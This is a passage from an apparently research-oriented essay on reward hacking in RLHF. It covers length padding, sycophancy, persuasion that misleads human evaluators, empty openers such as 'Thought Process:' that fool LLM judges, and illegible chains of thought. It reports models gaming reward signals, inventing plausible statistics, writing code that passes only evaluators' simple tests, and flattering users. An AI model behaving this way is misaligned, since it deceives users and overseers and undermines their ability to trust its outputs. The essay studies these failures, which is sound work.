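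With the likelihood term included, Pathmanathan and Huang found wrongly scored responses that were still readable, as measured by how much probability GPT-2, a small language model, assigned to the text. They designed the search to produce readable errors, so their result is little evidence of which errors are most common. But it shows that a search can use a reward model at every token and still produce normal text if it also has to keep the text likely under a language model.

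### The same comparison with image generators

Researchers also apply reinforcement learning to image generators, where the results are easy to see. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of small steps. The generator is the policy, and the evaluator scores the finished picture.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, gave early examples of both readable and unreadable exploits. When they rewarded a generator for pictures that make large JPEG files, it eventually produced noise with no recognisable content. In another experiment, they asked for a certain number of animals and used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to describe the result. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number. One picture shows eight turtles under the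 words "sixx ttutttas".

The two rewards explain much of the difference. File size is a fixed formula, and noise does make a JPEG file larger, so the noisy pictures don't exploit a learned evaluator's errors. The generator can also learn to make them gradually, since a little extra grain makes the file a little larger. Written numbers do exploit a weakness of LLaVA, and they resemble things that appear in ordinary pictures. Black and colleagues chose the pictures for their main comparisons by stopping before the generator began to deteriorate.

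They also compared reinforcement learning with a method that uses an evaluator's gradients to steer each picture as the generator makes it. On an evaluator of artistic quality, pictures of a wolf scored an average of 5.95 with the original generator, 6.14 with gradient steering and 6.63 after reinforcement learning. The comparison used one prompt and 50 pictures per method, but it shows that access to gradients doesn't guarantee a higher score.

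More recent systems are trained on learned evaluators of human preference, and the exploits they find usually still look like pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called Janus-Pro on several evaluators. A preference evaluator led to unrealistically bright colors, while evaluators that check for the requested objects led to simpler scenes. All of them led to distorted objects and extra limbs. Hong and colleagues then tested the evaluators on 202 pairs of pictures in which one picture had such a defect. The preference evaluator used in training scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, so training on it did little to discourage these defects.

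Instead of using reinforcement learning, several teams train generators by passing the gradient of the evaluator's score back through the picture and into the generator's parameters. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that this makes exploitation worse, because the generator gets direct information about how to raise the score. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) offers some support. Changing its method to resemble ReFL, a standard form of gradient training, made the pictures less realistic and more prone to garish colors and visible defects. But reinforcement learning produces much the same faults, and the pictures didn't turn into noise.

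McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, made a more direct comparison, with the same generator and reward throughout and no KL penalty. Their own method generates two slightly different pictures from the same prompt, compares their scores, and moves the generator towards the better one. In one variant they replaced this estimate with the evaluator's true gradient. In another, they also passed the gradient back through all the steps that produced the picture. A separate benchmark measured how well the pictures matched their prompts:

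| Training method | After 200 rounds | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (Flow-GRPO) | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Comparing pairs of pictures | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| True gradient of the evaluator | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| True gradient, passed back through every step | 66.69 | 68.78 |

Using the true gradient instead of the estimate made almost no difference. Passing it back through every step gave much worse results, but the benchmark doesn't show whether the generator was exploiting the evaluator or training badly. The earlier hypothesis that gradients make exploitation worse therefore remains unsettled.

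After long training, standard reinforcement learning sometimes produced pictures with a disturbing grid pattern, which came and went. McAllister and colleagues call this reward hacking, but because the pattern disappeared, they also infer that the evaluator probably scores such pictures slightly lower. That sounds more like drift than an exploit. They argue that most of each update in standard reinforcement learning is random noise that doesn't affect the reward, so the generator drifts in directions the evaluator barely measures. Their own method has less of this noise, and they never saw the grids with it, even after equally long training.

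Gradient attacks on text use the reward model's gradients and edit the tokens directly, without a language model writing them. The image methods also use gradients, but to train a generator that still has to produce the picture, and the typical results are garish colors and extra limbs. This suggests that gibberish comes more from editing the output directly than from using gradients.

Pictures differ from text in ways that limit the comparison. A generator can alter a picture slightly and change its score only slightly, whereas a language model has to replace a whole token. For the same reason, a gradient can't pass directly from a reward model through the chosen tokens to the policy that produced them. A matching experiment on text would need a fluent language model that produces blended tokens like those of Tiwari and colleagues, with no KL penalty to keep it fluent.

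## Why length, flattery and persuasion are the errors that training finds

Ordinary training can reinforce only text that the policy samples, and each change has to raise the score. Padding, flattery and persuasive argument meet both conditions, because a chat model already writes some of each and adding a little more can raise the score on almost any prompt. They also appeal to many of the people who compare responses, so the reward model learns to favor them from its training data. Its high scores for adversarial strings come instead from extrapolating to text that nobody labeled.

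### Length

Length is the simplest case of an exploit that grows by small steps. Suppose a policy's answers average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model scores longer answers slightly higher. An answer of 500 tokens is six standard deviations above the average, so the policy would write one about once in a billion samples. But about half of the answers in any batch are longer than average, and these tend to have positive advantages. If each update adds 5 tokens to the average and the spread stays the same, the policy averages 500 tokens after 60 updates, without ever having to sample an answer far from its current average.

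*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The policy they trained against this reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

The bias can come straight from the preference data, without a reward model or any sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related methods, which train the policy directly on people's comparisons. It cites earlier work in which DPO kept making a model's responses longer after the model's win rate had stopped improving.

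"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" examined Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts under seven strengths of the KL constraint. It measured how well response length alone predicted log(π/π_ref), which in DPO serves as the reward model's score, up to the factor β. Length predicted this quantity much better for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and better when the constraint held a model close to the reference policy.

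Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on the simplest features in the data when it has little capacity or must stay close to its starting point. Calculations of the penalty are consistent with this. If lengths are normally distributed, raising the average by one standard deviation adds as little as 0.5 nats of divergence, so length is among the first things that a tightly constrained policy can change. A stronger penalty may therefore reduce how much the policy changes overall but make length a larger share of what it learns.

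Adding a term that discouraged length to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training didn't stop overoptimization, which may have got worse. A policy that can't gain by writing more apparently goes wrong in other readable ways.

### People's taste for agreement

Researchers call flattery and unwarranted agreement sycophancy. An influential explanation is that people reward it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to rate 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. It rated each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views. The researchers predicted people's choices from these features alone and were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

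Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Optimization can greatly amplify a slight preference. If people choose the flattering response 56% of the time when everything else is equal, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score advantage of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's responses are flattering. Under the best policy for the KL-penalized objective, that share rises to 37% when β is 0.1 and to more than 99% when β is 0.03. This assumes that the reward model learns exactly this preference and that nothing else separates the two groups of responses.

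Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let p be the base rate of some trait, m₁ the average of exp(r/β) among the reference policy's responses that have the trait, and m₀ the average among those that lack it. Then

change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average over all responses. The sign depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. The size also depends on p(1 − p), which is greatest when the policy has the trait half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never has it. If m₁ is 2.7 times m₀, a trait found in half of all responses rises to 73%, and one found in 5% rises to 12.4%. One found in 0.1% rises only to 0.27%.

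So a moderate advantage in score changes behavior most where the model's own answers are mixed. It barely changes a model that is sure of a fact whatever the user says. Adversarial strings have such a low base rate that m₁ would have to be astronomically larger than m₀ for them to make up a noticeable share of the model's answers.

When β is small, exp(r/β) grows so quickly with r that a few flattering responses with very high scores can dominate m₁. Sycophancy can then increase even if the average flattering response scores lower than the average correction.

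### Where the score advantage comes from

Agreement's advantage has to come from comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the reward model gives agreeing responses higher rewards on average exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing response in these pairs are positive.

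Agreement can win most comparisons and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are clumsy and lose to agreement 60% of the time, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. Good corrections in the preference data can therefore have a large effect even if they are rare.

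To measure the advantage, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing responses scored higher for about 30–40%.

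In a second test, Shapira and colleagues checked whether this predicts the effect of optimization by drawing several responses from an ordinary chat model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Drawing more responses made the chosen answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This explains why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimized harder against the reward model used to train Claude 2.

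Simple counts of agreement can overstate the problem, however, because agreement isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labeled whether the user's claim was valid before counting. They examined three collections of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers acted as users; Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public voted on answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

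| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appears when the user is right. A reward model could still learn a general rule that agreement is good and apply it when the user is wrong.

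Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. The large figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the three collections differ in many other ways, so it is only weak evidence.

Language model graders may also be a source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade responses for values they chose as likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a three-billion-parameter model against these grades for 1,000 steps. Rubrics that emphasized the values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than matching rubrics that played them down.

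### Flattery that was there already

If base rates matter so much, flattery should be common before preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives the average sycophancy score across the three families on each of three benchmarks:

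| Benchmark | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. In all nine, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

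Their models were trained with DPO or a similar method, so the results don't show how much a long run of reinforcement learning against a reward model would amplify flattery. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and some of the flattery could have come from them. One of the larger increases, an 11.7-point rise in agreement with users' opinions in the OLMo 3 family, came during a final stage that rewarded checkable answers rather than human preferences.

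Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that different forms of sycophancy appear at different stages. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 open checkpoints from five families. Every purely pretrained model shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models largely kept an answer they had already given when the user merely objected. Every model with further training abandoned its answer after an objection more often than the pretrained model it came from.

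These findings partly disagree about where flattery comes from. Pretrained models did give way under pressure in the benchmark tests by Yang and colleagues, though that pressure included detailed rebuttals. For reinforcement learning, the exact origin matters less than the fact that the supervised model already flatters people often, so training has thousands of examples to compare from the first batch onwards.

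The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a change in the reward can make a model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

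The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. The company's assessment was early and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. But thumbs-up ratings would be risky because they come from the same users the model is flattering.

### Persuasion

A wrong answer can score well if it is convincing. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people, using a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.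 They had noticed in a pilot study that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgements earned more money, and nobody was told which answers came from a trained policy. Correctness barely improved in training, but approval rose:

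| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, and its invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant. After training, it argued consistently and invented plausible statistics, but its arguments were no more truthful. Its incorrect programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for. One of the trained model's programs passed all the tests that evaluators wrote for it but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

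This resembles the stylistic gains that policies made on process reward models, except that here the evaluators are people. The policy could reach it in small steps, because a slightly more consistent argument looks slightly more likely to be right.

The size of the effect is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded good but not whether it was true. The policy saw only the start of the passage, which lacked the information needed to answer about 88% of the questions. In a rerun of this set-up, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, a pattern that people judging one answer at a time would have no way to notice.

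Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy increased with the reward, reaching about 70%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result must therefore have depended on the model or the prompt as well as on the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

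The original team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators in a hurry can't check a long source either. Some labeling is like this, but ordinary training usually gives the policy a way to be right, and the experiment gave it almost none. The experiment's percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

The dispute helps to identify when persuasion becomes the exploit. A correct answer is also fluent, and it also raises the score if the policy can find it and the reward model can recognise it. If either condition fails, the responses in a batch differ mainly in how convincing they sound, and training can reinforce only that difference. The policy did not need to write anything other than ordinary English in either version of the experiment.

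### Errors of the reward model and errors of its teachers

Wen and colleagues distinguish true quality, the judgement of a person with limited time, and the score from the reward model. If we put all three on one scale, the amount by which an exploit is overrated splits into two parts:

- the reward model's own error = score − human judgement
- the inherited error = human judgement − true quality

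When a reward model overrates an adversarial string, almost all of the error is its own, because a person would reject the string on sight. Much of the error comes from the labelers, however, when the model overrates a flattering or misleading answer that they like. The summarization policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained learned to copy nearly all their text from the source. Their high reward probably also came from the labelers' judgments, since the labelers preferred the copied summaries.

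Padding can involve both errors. Labelers may prefer 300 words to 200 because the longer answer looks more thorough. If the extra words add nothing, the reward model inherits the labelers' error. A reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may also continue the trend and score 3,000 words higher still, even though nobody wants an answer that long.

Ordinary training should favor errors that the reward model inherited from human labelers, for two reasons. First, the policy starts out writing text much like the text that people labeled. The reward model predicts their judgement relatively well on such text, so a larger share of the remaining error comes from the labelers themselves. Second, a human weakness affects thousands of comparisons on many subjects, so the reward model learns it as a general rule. Its mistakes about unlabeled text are more likely to apply only to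 particular strings, though a few may be general too.

Still, ordinary training also finds some errors that originate in the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues trained some policies for too long, and human judges overruled the reward model on some of the responses, which were also readable. So inherited errors can't fully explain why exploits stay fluent.

### Labeling the policy's new outputs

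Many developers use iterated RLHF, in which they collect comparisons of the trained policy's responses, refit the reward model and train again. The new labels can correct errors that labelers can see, but they may strengthen errors that labelers share.

Suppose a policy did start to write strings like the one about the girl and her dog, which outscored GPT-5's story by 13 points. A labeler shown both would choose the story. That comparison would have a loss of 13, about the same as the total loss from 19 comparisons in which the reward model scored both responses equally. Refitting the reward model would therefore sharply lower the string's score.

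More labels do not correct flattery in this way. If labelers choose the flattering response 56% of the time, the best-fitting score advantage is 0.24, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise. If training also makes the policy more persuasive, the next round of labels may be worse than the last. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the policy had gone through one round of training. Nobody used their judgements to fit a second reward model, so this feedback loop remains an inference.

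Labels can also arrive too late to correct flattery. The relative scores of agreeing and correcting responses change only when labelers compare one with the other. Once the policy flatters people in every response, new pairs no longer include a plain alternative, so even labelers who dislike flattery can't vote against it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a small policy (410 million parameters) and even smaller reward models. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. A reward model with seven billion parameters labelled the comparisons and served as the measure of true quality.

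Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth under every design tested. Most methods gained little after the third round. Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives, possibly because the older pairs still contain responses without the policy's latest tendencies. Restarting every round from the original supervised model was also robust, whereas policies continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

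These results support the idea that repeated labeling partly repairs a reward model's own errors. They can't show what happens to errors inherited from labelers, because the same model supplied the labels and defined quality, which made its labels correct by definition. A suitable test would use hurried people as labelers and careful experts to judge quality, and would track flattery separately over several rounds.

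Researchers disagree about whether an easily fooled reward model is a problem if labeling continues. Optimists argue that developers deploy the policy and normally discard the reward model, so the reward model only has to be right about text that the current policy writes. Each batch of labels then makes it safe to optimize a little further. On this view, an adversarial string does no harm if the policy never writes it, and a labeler will see it if the policy does.

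However, human labeling is slow and costs money, so a policy can learn an exploit before enough labels arrive to correct it. The number of labels needed depends on how well each correction generalizes. A few rounds may be enough if rejecting one string lowers the scores of all similar strings, but the number of labels could grow exponentially if most exploits need their own corrections. Training on adversarial examples has made image classifiers and other networks harder to fool, but attackers still succeed. A policy rewarded for bad behavior before the corrections arrive might also learn to hide that behavior better instead of giving it up.

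The available experiments partly support each side. Bukharin and colleagues needed only about 1,000 rejected examples over two rounds to stop their attacker, which suggests good generalization, at least against that attacker. Wolf and colleagues still found overoptimization after four rounds, which suggests that some errors continue to go uncorrected. Even if the optimists are right about all the errors a labeler can see, the policy can still exploit the rest.

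### Runs that developers discard

Known exploits are mostly fluent partly because developers read what their models write. A developer who sees nonsense will stop the run, change the settings and try again. Nobody releases the failed model, and few people publish the failure. A policy that flatters people, however, may pass every check.

The GPT-4o update passed most of OpenAI's pre-release checks. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, has experienced staff talk to the model, and gives it to a small number of users. The update did well in the automated tests and the user trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. A model that wrote word salad would have failed in the first conversation. Wen and colleagues likewise note that, in research, developers can usually detect a bad run by reading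 a few examples, but misleading answers may mislead the developers too.

Such a filter can greatly distort the record. Suppose that 20% of runs become unreadable and another 20% learn obvious flattery. If developers discard 99% of the unreadable runs and 30% of the flattering ones, the surviving runs will include 70 times as many flattering ones as unreadable ones.

The filter also affects which training methods developers use. They have settled on learning rates, penalties and stopping rules partly because these keep the output readable. An experiment with the standard settings is therefore shaped by many earlier failed runs, even if the researchers report everything they observe.

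No developer seems to have published how many runs it abandoned and why, so there is no direct measure of the effect. Lambert's textbook treats garbled text as a familiar sign of a failing run, which suggests that unreadable output is more common in practice than in published cases.

The best indirect evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wanted training to go wrong and had no reason to hide nonsense. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for too long, Tiwari and colleagues trained them on process reward models, and Ackermann and colleagues trained them without a KL penalty. All these policies still wrote recognisable text. Only the sentiment classifier used by Ziegler and colleagues led an ordinary policy to write incoherent text.

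So fluent exploits are still more common than gibberish in runs that nobody had to clean up for release. But these experiments are few, small and short, and most used settings that earlier developers had found to be stable. Selection probably explains nearly all of the absence of gibberish from released products, and a smaller, unknown part of its rarity during training. Public logs from many runs, including failed ones, would allow a proper estimate.

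## When training does produce unreadable or degenerate text

Developers miss some strange output, and it gets published. It has at least three possible causes. The policy may have found an exploit, its language may have drifted during training, or the model may be sound but the software running it picks tokens incorrectly, which is a sampling fault. Repairing the evaluator and retraining should remove an exploit, while a sampling fault should disappear when someone else runs the same model correctly.

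### A judge that accepts an opening phrase

The clearest recent exploit of this kind is degenerate but readable. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. The evaluator was a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. The response received 1 point if the evaluator judged that it matched the reference, and 0 otherwise.

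The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote "Thought Process:" and nothing more 94.26% of the time. The rest were openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses. (The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on Qwen-7B stopped after much the same sentence.)

An opener like this is easy to sample because it requires only one unusual choice, whereas the string on Starling required 133 unlikely tokens in a row. Models often begin a solution with such a phrase, and the policy can pick the token that ends the response at any point. Suppose the original model began 1 response in 20 with "Thought Process:" and stopped there 1 time in 1,000, giving the empty response a probability of 1 in 20,000. The run drew four responses to each of 30,000 questions, or 120,000 in all, so the empty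 response would appear about six times even if training never made it more common.

The KL penalty would hardly discourage the opener. At the β of 0.01 that Zhao and colleagues used, the penalty would subtract about 0.1 points if the model always wrote the opener (ignoring how they rescaled rewards), but 13.4 points if it always wrote the Starling string, far more than this judge's maximum score.

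Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty responses on a range of judges. These are the shares that three of the judges accepted as correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems:

| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 89.0% | 35.9% | 14.8% |
| A colon | 90.8% | 24.4% | 15.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 90.9% | 21.1% | 2.6% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 90.8% | 53.6% | 6.4% |

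On these problems, the Qwen judge accepted a lone colon as readily as the phrase "Thought process:", but the policy settled on the phrase, probably because a chat model often writes it and almost never answers with only a colon. The phrase was also the safer choice on harder competition problems, where the judge accepted it 82.3% of the time, compared with 49.3% for a colon and 17.9% for a blank space.

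Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. Consistent with this, hiding the question from the judge cut the average acceptance rate for the ten empty responses on the grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. A judge with this fault might also accept plenty of gibberish, but the policy would still tend to find the ordinary phrase first.

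The fault was fairly easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A judge trained on the mixture accepted almost none of the ten responses. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. A judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1% on average, though its worst case was 11.5%. The test used a fixed list of responses, and a policy in training could look for others.

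### Reasoning that nobody scores

Most reports of gibberish in recent models concern the chain of thought, the long working-out that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Training usually scores only the answer, so it changes the reasoning only through the reasoning's contribution to a highly rewarded answer (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

Gibberish in the reasoning can't exploit an evaluator that scores only the final answer. It does test whether pretraining alone is enough to keep a model's text fluent. A half-garbled passage has to outscore fluent ones when a reward model scores the whole response, but in unscored reasoning it is penalized only if it leads to a wrong answer. Many of these runs also drop the KL penalty. If pretraining were enough, the reasoning should stay readable even under these conditions.

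In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 models and found that their reasoning was often hard to read. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The problem was worse on harder questions, and larger models' reasoning tended to be less readable than that of smaller models trained in the same way. Claude models' reasoning was noticeably more readable.

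The switch back to clear prose suggests that these models stay fluent where the reward or the training examples require it. It also shows that gibberish in the reasoning needn't spread to the answer, even though the same network writes both. The Claude exception might fit this pattern, since Anthropic has said that it trained its models' reasoning directly until Claude 4.5, and that later models still learned from examples of the older models' reasoning.

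Jose also tested whether the unreadable parts were useful. Cutting off the reasoning at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, but this also removed any readable steps that would have come later, so the drop may not be due only to losing the unreadable text. A fairer test would cut readable reasoning at the same point and compare the drops in accuracy.

### The dispute over DeepSeek R1

Part of the evidence also turned out to be doubtful because the unreadable text may have come from badly configured servers. R1's weights are public, and many companies run the model for customers. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reports having used R1 a great deal and usually finding its reasoning fluent. But a badly configured server could make it produce what the post calls "token soup", text that looks almost like randomly chosen tokens. The samples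 in Jose's paper looked like this.

So nostalgebraist ran Jose's own code again on 100 difficult science questions, with three responses to each, and changed only the hosting company. As before, GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read, with higher scores for worse text:

| | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Very illegible responses (7 or more) | 20.3% | 0% |
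| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The paper reports that 29.4% of responses were very illegible, a figure nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce from the published data. No response from the new host scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were merely repetitive or full of chemical notation.

Both hosts apparently stored the model's weights in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The new host was also more accurate on the questions where the original host's text was least readable. On questions where that text had an average illegibility of at least 7, the original host's answers were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for the new host. If the strange text had been a private language that worked better than ordinary text, the readable version of the model should have done worse.

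A sampling fault can also produce a pattern that seems to come from training. Suppose a server slips into nonsense once every 10,000 tokens on average. The chance of at least one slip would be about 10% in a 1,000-token chain of thought, 86% in a 20,000-token one, and 3% in a 300-token answer. Hard questions would seem to cause gibberish because they lead to longer reasoning, and final answers would usually look clean because they are short.

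Jose replied that the argument was convincing and that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. Jose wrote that the right approach would have been to test each host's accuracy first instead of relying on the hosts' labels. The grader had also scored some readable but hard-to-follow reasoning as more illegible than it was. But Jose thought that the results for the Qwen models might depend less on the host, and that some other experiments still suggested that models get some use from illegible reasoning. Jose and nostalgebraist agreed that text can help a model reach an answer even if clearer text would have helped more, though nostalgebraist suspected that the token soup hadn't helped at all.

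*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another attempt to reproduce the results, with similar trouble finding the behavior in open models and using a language model to detect it. Its author noticed that scores varied between graders and might have been affected by Chinese words that made sense in context. When the author had QwQ answer from complete chains of thought, the less legible ones led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for their length.

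The original figures for R1 are therefore poor evidence that training makes reasoning unreadable, though it may still do so in other models. Even nostalgebraist found that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 starts out odd but legible and soon stops making sense. DeepSeek also saw R1's reasoning mix languages during training and added a reward for keeping to one language.

### Drift, leftovers and compression

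Researchers have proposed several explanations for the strange text that training sometimes produces. The simplest is drift. If the reward depends only on the answer, two ways of writing the same step are equally good, so training does not correct the policy when chance makes the odder one more common. In a simple biological model of such neutral change, a trait's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share. By that rule, a habit found in 1 response in 1,000 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. A policy has thousands of rare habits, so a few of them could become common. A string with a probability of 10^−582 has no realistic chance of becoming common this way.

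A second explanation is that training reinforces useless text, because every token in a successful response gets credit. Suppose half of a policy's attempts are long and 40% of those are right, while only 20% of the short ones are. If one long attempt in ten contains a burst of nonsense that doesn't affect the result, attempts with nonsense are right 40% of the time, compared with 30% for all attempts. They have a positive advantage on average, so training makes the nonsense more common along with the long attempts.

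Meta observed something like this when it trained its Code World Model, a language model for programming. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later if training had reinforced some successful attempts that contained it. Jose favored a version of this explanation in a comment on *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous 1a3orn. In Jose's view, the odd tokens express none of the reasoning, but the model has come to rely on them slightly, so removing them would do some harm.

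Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes evidence that the words in a chain of thought can matter little. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' reasoning barely affected their answers to math questions. These results mostly concern readable text, but they make the first two explanations more plausible, because a step that doesn't affect the answer can turn into nonsense.

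The third explanation is that the text is useful shorthand. *The Slogan Strikes Again* discusses some very strange reasoning that Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced while playing a game, which became quite legible to people who learned its notation. The post's guess is that the model learned to compress because training limited the length of its reasoning. A NashTech company blog illustrates the benefit with the card game FreeCell, where a move takes about 10 tokens in prose and 6 in a compact notation. Within 1,200 tokens, a model could keep track of 200 moves instead of 120.

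These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Deleting the odd text | A tighter limit on length | A small reward for readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Accuracy barely changes | No clear effect | Readable text at almost no cost |
| Leftovers | Accuracy falls a little | Odd text becomes rarer | Readable text at little cost |
| Compression | Accuracy falls a lot | Odd text becomes more common | Longer reasoning or lower accuracy |

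So far, drift or leftovers fit the evidence on random-looking text better than compression does. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language lowered R1's performance only slightly. Jose drew 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between readability and correctness, though the two were correlated, positively or negatively, on many individual questions. Compression is a more convincing explanation for the game notation, because people could learn to read it, which they couldn't do with randomly chosen words.

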